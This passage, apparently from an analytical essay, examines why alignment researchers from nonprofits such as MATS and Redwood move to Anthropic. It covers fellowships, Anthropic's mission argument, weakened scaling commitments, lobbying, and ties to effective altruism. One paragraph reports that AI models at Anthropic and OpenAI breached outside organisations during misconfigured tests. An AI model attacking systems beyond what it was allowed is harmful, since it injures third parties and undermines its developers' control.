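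These hires also affect the count of nonprofit-trained researchers. Some Anthropic fellows may have done no alignment research before the fellowship, and counting them as nonprofit-trained would raise Anthropic's share as its programme expands. Leaving out all the fellows would also be a mistake, because some may have trained at a nonprofit first. MATS describes one security project as joint work with the Anthropic Fellows Program, so adding up the alumni of both programmes could count some people twice.

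The conversion rate counts every fellow who joins Anthropic, including those who would have joined without the programme. People apply because they are already interested in the company, and Anthropic picks those it considers most promising. Suppose 35 of 100 fellows join, a conversion rate of 35%. If 30 of them would have got jobs at Anthropic anyway, the fellowship changed where five people worked. If only 10 would have done so, it changed where 25 people worked.

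A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 35% of fellows and 20% of these applicants later joined Anthropic, the programme would probably have raised the chance of joining by about 15 percentage points. Some of that increase might come from fellows who already wanted to join but received an offer only because a mentor had seen their work, rather than from persuasion. Anthropic has not published a comparison like this, so its conversion rate is good evidence that the fellowship is a major hiring route but weak evidence that it changes people's preferences.

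OpenAI's Safety Fellowship came later and is a pilot running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, receive a stipend and computing support, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley. OpenAI says it puts research ability ahead of particular credentials, as Anthropic does. Fellows do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they may learn less about working there than an employee would.

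Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* puts the stipend at $3,850 a week (about $16,700 a month) and the computing budget at about $15,000 a month. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, with up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. OpenAI's fellowship therefore pays well enough to compete for fellows, but it won't have a meaningful conversion rate until its first cohort finishes, and it can't explain where researchers went in 2025.

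Google DeepMind does not appear to have a comparable safety fellowship. It recruits through MATS and job advertisements. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least three years' experience in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. Some recent fellowship graduates could not meet that requirement, though many people who have never worked on AI safety could. The comparison is imperfect because the DeepMind role is a permanent job and Anthropic's fellowship is temporary training. But between early 2025 and autumn 2026, neither of the other labs seems to have matched Anthropic's large entry route for less experienced researchers.

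### Did MATS create the interest in labs?

Before a careers fair in the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked fellows which organisations they most wanted to see there. The top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Only 23 of the 63 fellows answered, and fellows may want to meet an employer without wanting to work for it. The result still started a useful argument about where the interest came from.

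Akash, a commenter who worked on AI policy, doubted that labs were the best places for most fellows. He thought many could do more good at METR, at a government AI safety institute or in a new organisation. Kidd answered that most fellows worked on research agendas for which the labs had world-leading teams. Many fellows had told MATS staff that they liked the idea of working at a government institute or an evaluations organisation but preferred to continue their current research.

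Interpretability was the clearest example. It made up 44% of the cohort's research, compared with 18% for evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and 17% for oversight and control. Nanda called Anthropic "clearly a fantastic option" for interpretability and thought DeepMind and OpenAI were decent options. He said the main places to do such work outside the labs were Apollo and various academic groups. He also thought oversight research often required a lot of computing power and access to frontier models.

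Akash accepted that fellows' research topics could lead them towards labs, but argued that MATS was partly responsible for those topics because it selected the mentors and fellows and could have chosen more people interested in governance. He pointed to ERA, another fellowship, which planned for two thirds of its fellows to work on governance or technical governance. He also suspected that people who wanted to work at a lab might choose research that would help them get there.

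Kidd replied that MATS had tried to find more governance mentors. It had approached 25 researchers for its next two programmes, and seven more people had expressed interest. He said that other fellowships already employed much of the available talent, and that some policy researchers might not want a public connection with MATS's community in Berkeley. He added that most of the fellows had been heading for technical careers before they applied. MATS had some data on this last point, because interpretability was also the most popular subject among fellow and mentor applicants.

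That popularity counts against the idea that MATS created the interest from nothing. It doesn't refute Akash's argument, because people decide whether to apply partly based on the mentors MATS already has. Another commenter thought that funding had also pushed the field towards work that labs could do. Separating these effects would require knowing what applicants wanted before they looked at MATS and how their plans changed during the programme.

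Fellows might also have wanted to work at labs for the money or status. Kidd thought this was true of some, but noted that mentors had rated the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk. The same commenter objected that many of those mentors had chosen to work at or closely with labs. Kidd responded that mentors at labs had given an average rating of 7.3, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. He acknowledged that the mentors at labs might have judged more strictly, had less committed fellows, or both.

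MATS has since changed its mix of subjects. For summer 2024, it planned to reduce interpretability from 44% to 35% of fellows' research and increase oversight and control from 17% to 27%. For the following winter, Filan and Kidd report that MATS accepted a smaller share of mentor applicants in interpretability than in evaluations or in oversight and control. These changes probably did little to steer fellows away from labs, since seven of the ten mentors MATS listed under oversight and control came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

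The match of topics explains well why technical fellows look to labs, but it explains less well why they would choose Anthropic over Google DeepMind. If about 28 fellows worked on interpretability in the winter of 2023–24, including all of Nanda's, more than a third of the interpretability fellows had a DeepMind mentor. Anthropic's interpretability team may have been more attractive, but a fellow could continue the same general line of research at either lab.

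### Joint projects and Fabien Roger's move

Experienced researchers can get to know a lab without joining a fellowship. Fabien Roger had done almost all his research at Redwood when he announced he would join Perez's team at Anthropic. He had already talked with Perez many times, so Perez knew what he could contribute. Some of the research the team planned to pursue had grown out of work at Redwood, so Roger could continue with ideas he had helped develop.

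Roger said he didn't endorse everything Anthropic did. His main reason for moving was that he might do better or more impactful research there. He planned to decide after several months whether to stay, return to Redwood or go somewhere else. One commenter encouraged him to write down what he meant by good research before he started, in case his standards gradually shifted towards the kind of work Anthropic does. Roger said he had set out his thinking in a private document.

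About a year after the move, he had decided to stay for the time being. He had underestimated the value of Anthropic's internal data, especially records of how hundreds of employees used coding agents, but overestimated how much easier the company would make experiments that a well-funded nonprofit could also run. He had produced relatively little that year, largely, he thought, because he lacked projects with good enough core ideas. He intended to collaborate more closely with his former colleagues at Redwood.

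Roger's account is unusually detailed, but it describes one person's choice, and he wrote the assessment while working at Anthropic. There is no public count of how many researchers joined a lab after a joint project. Roger's move did give fellows one more person who could introduce them to Anthropic. MATS had listed him as a Redwood mentor for winter 2024–25, and by summer 2026 he was mentoring fellows as an Anthropic employee.

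## Anthropic's mission as a reason to join

Nonprofit researchers get to know Anthropic through mentors and joint projects, but that doesn't explain why people who think AI could cause a catastrophe would work for a company that builds it. Anthropic has an argument that addresses this worry directly, and some of those who joined have described how far it persuaded them.

### The argument for being at the frontier

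Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave the lead to developers who care less about safety. It adds that commercial success lets it study frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

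Anthropic set out a longer version of this argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that safety researchers need to work on large models because the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods don't work on small models, and researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on them could provide convincing evidence of the danger.

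Anthropic admitted that this research could speed up the technology it was worried about. It also said that AI safety might be unsolvable, in which case its role would be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It would act as though safety might be unsolvable until it had good evidence otherwise.

Anthropic's bet makes sense only if other companies would build powerful AI anyway, if Anthropic is more careful than they are, and if adding a competitor doesn't speed everyone up enough to cancel the benefit of that care. Meeting those conditions would be an argument for Anthropic's existence, but a researcher at Redwood or METR would still have to decide whether they would do more good by joining it than by staying where they are.

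OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tell safety researchers that the stakes are high. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and when it recruited for Superalignment in 2023, it warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lead to human extinction. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its AGI safety team has told other alignment researchers that it is the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

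OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build AGI and make sure it went well, while Anthropic says a major reason it exists is to do safety research on frontier models. Someone who joins its Alignment team can therefore feel that they are doing what the company exists to do.

This distinction has become less sharp. Anthropic and OpenAI both hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made that case in September 2026 while calling for labs to slow down. A researcher choosing between the two companies now hears similar arguments from both and has to judge which one is sincere.

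### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is one of the most detailed public explanations of a move to Anthropic. Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, eventually leading a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He isn't a typical nonprofit-trained researcher, since he came from a funder and does philosophy rather than experiments, but he set out the case against his decision as fully as the case for it.

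Carlsmith was drawn partly by the chance to help write Claude's constitution. He raised the objection that if the main danger is a model that ignores its instructions, better instructions won't help much. He gave this some weight, but thought a model could also do great harm while following its instructions, and that their content might affect how well training gets a model to obey them. Anthropic now credits him with writing significant parts of many sections of the document. He also wanted to see firsthand how a lab works, after years of writing about AI development from a distance.

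Carlsmith expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He listed things that a frontier company is well placed to do, such as studying alignment on the best models and sharing the results, demonstrating frightening behaviour in its own models, and supporting good regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, but was wary of relying on this when doing them would seriously hurt its business. The industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic, and he added that anyone imagining this should consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

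His decision didn't depend on that judgement. Carlsmith thought people he knew were doing good and right safety work at institutions much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. By this reasoning, a safety researcher could work at any of the three labs. Anthropic's mission affected his choice among them. He was more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he felt better about its attitude to safety and thought its values were closer to his own.

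Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in that. He didn't believe that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and thought a wiser world would not allow any company to try. He could imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. He also accepted that he was adding to the concentration of safety researchers at one company.

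He also worried that working for a lab would limit what he could say or distort what he believed. He agreed in advance that Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but that he can write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

One reader thought Carlsmith had written a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion, and suggested he work towards an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. Carlsmith had partly anticipated the suggestion. He supports restraint on AI development, but thinks someone also has to learn how to make AI systems safe, since many proposals for a pause are meant to allow time for that work. He also thinks labs can help bring about restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

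### Other accounts, and why they are a biased sample

Others who came from nonprofits have given the mission less weight. Roger moved from Redwood mainly for the chance to do better research, and Treutlein credited MATS with matching him to Hubinger.

Hubinger, who came from MIRI, has written more about Anthropic's strategy. In March 2024 he described it as writing commitments that would keep the company from contributing to catastrophic risk, and building and releasing models only within them. By September 2026 Anthropic had dropped one of the most important of those commitments. Hubinger still worked there, but not because he believed the company had the risk under control. Nolan reported that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

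Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. Speaking for himself in an interview, he said he would want no part in developing a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether an AI company's decision to stop would prompt governments and other companies to act, or whether they would dismiss it and carry on. Someone who thinks this way can work at a frontier lab without expecting an unconditional promise to pause.

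In these accounts, the mission mostly made Anthropic an acceptable place to work, while the work or the people attracted researchers to it. But few of those who joined have explained their decision publicly, and those few are probably not representative. Researchers who moved because of the mission may feel they owe former colleagues an explanation, while those who moved for a higher salary have little reason to say so publicly.

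Suppose the mission was the main reason for 20 of 100 joiners. If 10 of those 20 wrote about their decision, and only 8 of the other 80 did, there would be 18 accounts. The mission would be the main reason in 56% of the accounts, although it was the main reason for only 20% of the joiners. Accounts from researchers who turned Anthropic down or never applied would not be among them.

Employees also have reasons to be tactful. Carlsmith shared his post with Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Anthropic used to ask some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and at least some of these agreements also barred signers from revealing that the agreements existed. Neel Nanda, who worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, confirmed that he had signed one. After the agreements became public in 2024, Anthropic said it was removing such terms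 and would not enforce the old ones. Critical accounts from the company's early years may still be missing.

Money can affect people's judgement without their noticing. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, partly to donate more and partly for his own security and to help his family. Another employee with shares doubted that the shares influenced their thinking much. This employee was more concerned about the influence of their social circle, their stable and prestigious job, and not wanting to hurt people's feelings.

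### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

Critics of Anthropic point out that Dario Amodei and several of his future co-founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and published the scaling laws that showed how predictably models improve with more data and computing power. These critics argue that Google's leaders did not commit to a comparable effort until ChatGPT succeeded, and that Chinese investors also waited. If so, powerful AI was coming soon partly because people who said they were worried about it had sped up its development.

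This is a stronger argument against founding Anthropic in 2021 than against joining it in 2026, when several rich companies would keep competing even if it closed. Still, a leading competitor can push the others to move faster. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers have sped up AI progress in the past, and he counts the company's contribution to the race as a real harm. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though no one has measured either.

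The critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022. Two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, reportedly believed after talking with Amodei that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by Anthropic's own account did push the frontier. Some employees replied that Anthropic had made holding back a priority at the time but had never explicitly committed to it.

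Carlsmith thinks that if Anthropic did make and break such a commitment, people should trust its other safety commitments less. But he takes the costly delay as evidence that the company's reluctance was sincere, and he distinguishes giving up that reluctance from breaking a promise. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, objected more generally that *Core views* did not discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, which he expected to favour acceleration, or explain how the company would resist them.

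### The weakened commitments

Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to planning for a pause in training in case one proved necessary. Critics say that Anthropic later removed this commitment without announcing it. In October 2024 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of risk before training models at the level below. In May 2025, a week before it released its first model under stricter security rules, it narrowed the protection those rules required against theft by its own employees.

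The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 and gave up its pledge to pause. Under the old rule, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals and reports on risk. It also commits to match competitors' safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

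Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The company warns in its policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also pointed out that governments had begun to prioritise competitiveness and growth.

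Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is a personal defence of the change. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that Anthropic had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise.

Anthropic's own staff seem to have encouraged that impression. In a discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled asking employees about the supposed promise not to push the frontier. In almost every conversation, the employees contrasted it with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that the commenter should hold Anthropic to. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, so his account of what they meant doesn't establish what early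 recruits heard.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP at first but became more positive after studying it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it welcomed the risk reports, although they still rely largely on Anthropic's assessment of itself. Its main concern was that without the pledge, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge closely resembles its reason for existing. If a careful company should be at the frontier because others will build dangerous AI anyway, it should arguably also keep going when its own models become dangerous, as long as its rivals are worse. The pledge had limited that reasoning. Version 3.0 may seem consistent to researchers who joined because they accepted the argument, but it removes a reason to stay for those who joined because of the limit.

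### Lobbying on regulation

In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans. The state could have sued over inadequate plans even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted the bill to focus on companies that caused catastrophes, and it argued against creating a state agency to oversee developers. By one critic's count, legislators met five of Anthropic's nine requests in full and three in part, but Anthropic never formally supported the final bill.

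Anthropic argued that the field was too young for the state to set detailed standards. Its own scaling policy had taken months to draft, and it found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. Critics answered that the bill was already flexible, and that ordinary law punishes reckless driving whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Anthropic has mostly favoured laws that require transparency. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency legislation, export controls on chips and similar measures "are not enough", but that they had felt like all that was possible. He thought the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable in the preceding months. Carlsmith, writing earlier, thought he might well have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

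The critic who counted Anthropic's requests also thought that other AI companies had behaved much worse over SB 1047. Most of the criticism is that Anthropic falls short of its own promises or of an ideal company, so it is a better argument for staying at a nonprofit than for joining OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Whether the mission still attracted people in 2026

If researchers join Anthropic for its mission, the events of 2026 should have deterred some of them. Five months after the policy change, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and both labs paused some training while they investigated, according to Nolan. But a researcher alarmed by these incidents had no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI.

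In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan reported that Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, thought its staff had not absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he said, but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Coxon was therefore rejecting the argument that brings many people to Anthropic.

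SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worked on the pretraining team, so his resignation is weak evidence about alignment researchers. But it was unusual. Nolan noted that Anthropic had largely avoided public resignations of this kind and that most such criticism had been aimed at OpenAI.

Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, agreed with parts of Coxon's warning while continuing to work there. Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team and said he was speaking for himself, wrote that companies carry on because they need to make money and worry that a more careless rival would win, and that nobody has yet found a dependable method of alignment. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at Anthropic, had called for tools to slow automated AI development.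 Staff who can protest without resigning may do so, in which case a count of departures would miss much of their discontent.

No public figures compare how many safety researchers joined or left Anthropic before and after February 2026. Zeki's finding that a quarter of the people leaving DeepMind went to Anthropic covers a full year and all kinds of technical staff. MATS listed 11 Anthropic mentors for autumn 2026, so the company's researchers were still meeting potential recruits, but that list excludes anyone who had left.

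Departure rates for safety staff at all three labs would be better evidence. If Anthropic's rate had doubled after the policy change while the others stayed the same, the change would be a plausible cause, but if all three rates had doubled, an industry-wide cause would be more likely.

Anthropic's planned public listing would complicate even that comparison. Nolan reported that the company filed confidentially in June and could go public as early as mid-October, at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. This gives employees with doubts a strong financial reason to stay until they can sell their shares, and researchers with offers a strong reason to accept. If many safety researchers leave after the listing, it will be hard to tell whether they had lost faith in the mission or could now afford to leave.

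## Personal and funding ties to effective altruism

Researchers who doubt Anthropic's written commitments may still trust the people who run the company. Several of its founders, early investors and first overseers had links to effective altruism, the movement that funded much independent alignment research. A nonprofit researcher could easily know one of them or have a mutual acquaintance. News reports and official documents establish most of these links, but there is much less evidence that the links affected where anyone chose to work.

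### The founders and their first investors

As a little-known graduate student, Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of his income to effective charities. His name is 43rd on the public list, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek article based on a Wall Street Journal report. At least 50 of Anthropic's current and former employees, executives and investors have signed, including co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

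All seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges together at almost $38 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. People outside the movement make large pledges too, but Transformer expected effective altruism to have an outsized influence on where the staff's money goes. Transformer is itself close to this network, as its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

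Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic, had started Open Philanthropy with his wife, Cari Tuna, and Holden Karnofsky, and is still its biggest funder. He was therefore funding independent alignment research while holding a stake in a company that would hire some of the people doing it. A machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki also names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as an early investor with ties to effective altruism.

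FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's best-known supporters until FTX collapsed and he went to prison for fraud. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that the stake sold for $884 million in 2024 and that the money went towards repaying FTX's customers.

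These investors became less important as the company grew. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. By then, its largest private investors included venture capital firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026). Researchers who joined in 2021 came to a company that relied partly on the movement's donors, but by 2026 it no longer did.

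### Holden Karnofsky's route to Anthropic

Karnofsky left a job in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do. Open Philanthropy grew out of a GiveWell project. When it announced his departure, Open Philanthropy credited him with leading it to put much more weight on preventing global catastrophes, and with increasing its grants from single-digit millions of dollars a year to many hundreds of millions. Few people had more influence over the funding available for independent alignment research.

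Holden Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and later became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He planned to study which AI capabilities could make a catastrophe more likely, how to spot them early, and what protective measures they would require. He also wrote about the principles behind voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

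Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 to work on that policy and on other safety planning. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Mathews and Goldman found that the company had not announced the appointment, but it confirmed his role when asked. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He was once Dario Amodei's roommate, and the couple lived with Dario while they were engaged.

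Karnofsky's career connects the field's main funder to Anthropic more directly than any investment does. Carlsmith also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, in November 2025. But both men came from a funder rather than a nonprofit like Redwood or METR, and two senior appointments can't explain dozens of junior ones. If Karnofsky influenced the junior hires, he probably did so indirectly, by making Anthropic seem a more acceptable employer to people who respected his judgement.

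### Who sits on the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the first five trustees, whom the company's board chose after a year-long search. Two had close ties to nonprofit alignment research: Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, and Zach Robinson, then interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, an umbrella charity for effective altruist projects.

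The other three were Jason Matheny of RAND, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Bahl and Shah ran organisations that work on health and poverty in poor countries. These are among the movement's main causes, but many people who work on them are not effective altruists.

Existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and recent choices have come from a wider range of backgrounds. They include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had also become a trustee. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky's former employer, but this professional connection is little evidence of his views on effective altruism.

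The trustees have less power than a prospective employee might assume. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the Trust generally elects a majority of the board, but a company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to stockholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. A researcher's trust in Anthropic should therefore depend more on its founders than on its trustees.

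### How ties could change a job choice

Trust in Anthropic's leaders could make researchers more willing to apply or accept an offer. In *Mikhail Samin’s Shortform*, Samin claims that dozens of people work on AI capabilities at Anthropic because they think it is good for the company to be at the frontier, though they would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin, a critic who thinks these people are wrong, gives no source for the number.

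Even if Samin is right, trust may matter less for alignment researchers than for people who make models more capable, who have to believe that the company will use those models well. An alignment researcher can believe, as Carlsmith does, that good safety research is worth doing even at a harmful institution.

Knowing the leaders can also lead people to trust them too much. One outsider recalled Anthropic employees saying that Amodei gave convincing answers to difficult questions at internal meetings. The outsider warned that a leader who is good at reassuring people may leave them with a false impression. Moskovitz, after all, had spoken to Amodei and still misunderstood, or was misled about, whether Anthropic would push the frontier.

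Friends at a lab mostly affect whether a researcher hears about a job and gets an offer. They can mention an opening, describe a manager, or vouch for a candidate, as a fellowship mentor would. If 55% of the movement's safety researchers work at Anthropic, as one person estimated, someone with 20 friends spread evenly across that group would have about 11 there. But those friendships would partly result from Anthropic's earlier hiring, so they can't explain how the concentration began. None of the three labs appears to have published how many safety researchers it hired through personal referrals.

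There is better evidence about attendance at events. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Distance doesn't explain OpenAI's low number, since its headquarters are also in San Francisco, but it might partly explain Google DeepMind's, since many of its safety staff are in London.

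Most of the Anthropic employees may have registered because they were already part of the movement, which would make their attendance a poor measure of recruitment. The presence of three recruiters is better evidence, since they presumably went to find candidates. No one has reported how many people they met or hired.

Shared offices in Berkeley could work in a similar way. Researchers at Constellation can meet people from several organisations over lunch, without an interview or application. But OpenAI's fellows can work there too, and there is no public count of how many employees from each lab do. Constellation may give Bay Area labs an advantage over Google DeepMind's London team, but there is no good evidence that it favours Anthropic over OpenAI.

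80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, advises people on careers that do a lot of good. One critic complained that it kept recommending Anthropic to talented engineers after the company became more commercial. It has also interviewed Karnofsky. One person recalled hearing him justify Anthropic in the interview, but thought a critic's account of the company's conduct undercut some of what he said. The recommendation and the interview would have brought Anthropic to the attention of people looking for jobs in AI safety.

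Advice to join Anthropic would help explain the difference between the labs only if 80,000 Hours recommended the others less strongly. The critic was also talking about engineers, while most MATS fellows already have a research topic and a mentor when they look for a job. Measuring the effect of the advice would require asking researchers to rank the three labs before and after getting it. Asking Anthropic's staff whether they had used 80,000 Hours would not be enough, because many would have been interested in the company anyway.

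### OpenAI and Google DeepMind had ties too

In the late 2010s, the movement had strong ties to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. Christiano worked there, as did the Amodeis and other future founders of Anthropic. Karnofsky has disclosed that he has a financial interest in both companies through his wife.

Much of this network left OpenAI at about the same time. The Amodeis and several colleagues resigned in late 2020 to start Anthropic, and Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board ended the following year. If researchers follow people they know, many should have preferred OpenAI before 2021 and Anthropic afterwards. The available evidence roughly fits this, but researchers who cared only about which company took safety more seriously could have made the same switch, since Anthropic's founders left partly because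 they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety.

DeepMind's connections go back further. In the online argument that produced the 55% estimate, one participant said that MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders and had got Sam Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI. Another thought it unfair to blame MIRI for what followed, but did not dispute that MIRI had made the introductions.

The first participant also thought Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, might be an ally on safety, but worried that Google's founders would have the final say. Anthropic's founders control most of the company's votes, so a researcher who knows and trusts them has more assurance about Anthropic than one who knows and trusts Hassabis has about Google DeepMind.

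Personal and funding ties to effective altruism can't fully explain where researchers went. Google DeepMind has no comparable family or investment connection to the movement today, yet it has built a sizeable safety team and supplied many MATS mentors. Hiring also depends on open positions, which Anthropic seems to have been adding faster than its competitors. Ties might still influence candidates who have similar offers from two labs, or help some people get an offer.

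One way to look for such an influence would be to compare researchers who were more and less involved in the movement. Suppose 100 former fellows joined the three labs, half of them active in effective altruism. If 35 of those 50 chose Anthropic and only 20 of the others did, involvement would be a good predictor of the choice. But the reason might be that members worry more about catastrophic risk, rather than that they have friends at the company. The comparison would have to be among people with similar beliefs about AI.

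### Whether shared friends mean shared views

The person who made the 55% estimate argued that effective altruism and Anthropic overlap so much that they should be treated as closely connected. They pointed out that Open Philanthropy's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. They also argued that employees tend to defer to their company, so a movement with so many members at Anthropic will tend to defer to it too.

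Another participant replied that people in the Bay Area can have many friends in common and still disagree profoundly. They thought Anthropic's leaders have very different views from most of the movement's safety researchers. A researcher who talks regularly with people who used to work on AI at Open Philanthropy believed that Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, and that Karnofsky, Carlsmith and their former colleagues generally put it higher. This researcher also thought Amodei doubts that intelligence far above the human level would bring large further gains.

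Amodei has publicly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the 5% figure, because the 25% could include other disasters. One participant thought Amodei was also very worried about AI enabling a permanent dictatorship. Still, the 5% is someone else's impression of his beliefs, so it should carry less weight than his own statement.

The two sides also disagreed about what the leaders of Anthropic and the movement have in common. The person behind the 55% estimate accepted that their views differ, but thought both groups were reluctant to discuss speculative dangers and concerned with seeming credible. The researcher who knew the former Open Philanthropy staff agreed that Amodei and Kaplan were reluctant to discuss such dangers, but thought the staff were not, since they had spent years thinking through dangers that did not yet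 exist. The researcher had never felt any pressure from the staff to play down the risk.

The exchange is a good reason not to treat friendship as a measure of agreement. Friendships could still affect hiring, because people often work for leaders they disagree with. Hubinger's estimate of the danger, for example, is well above the one this researcher attributed to Amodei. A researcher who has known a company's leaders for years may think they are wrong about the risk and still expect them to listen. But a recruit with many friends at Anthropic could also join because they wrongly assume that its leaders share those friends' views.

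### How Anthropic's leaders describe the connection

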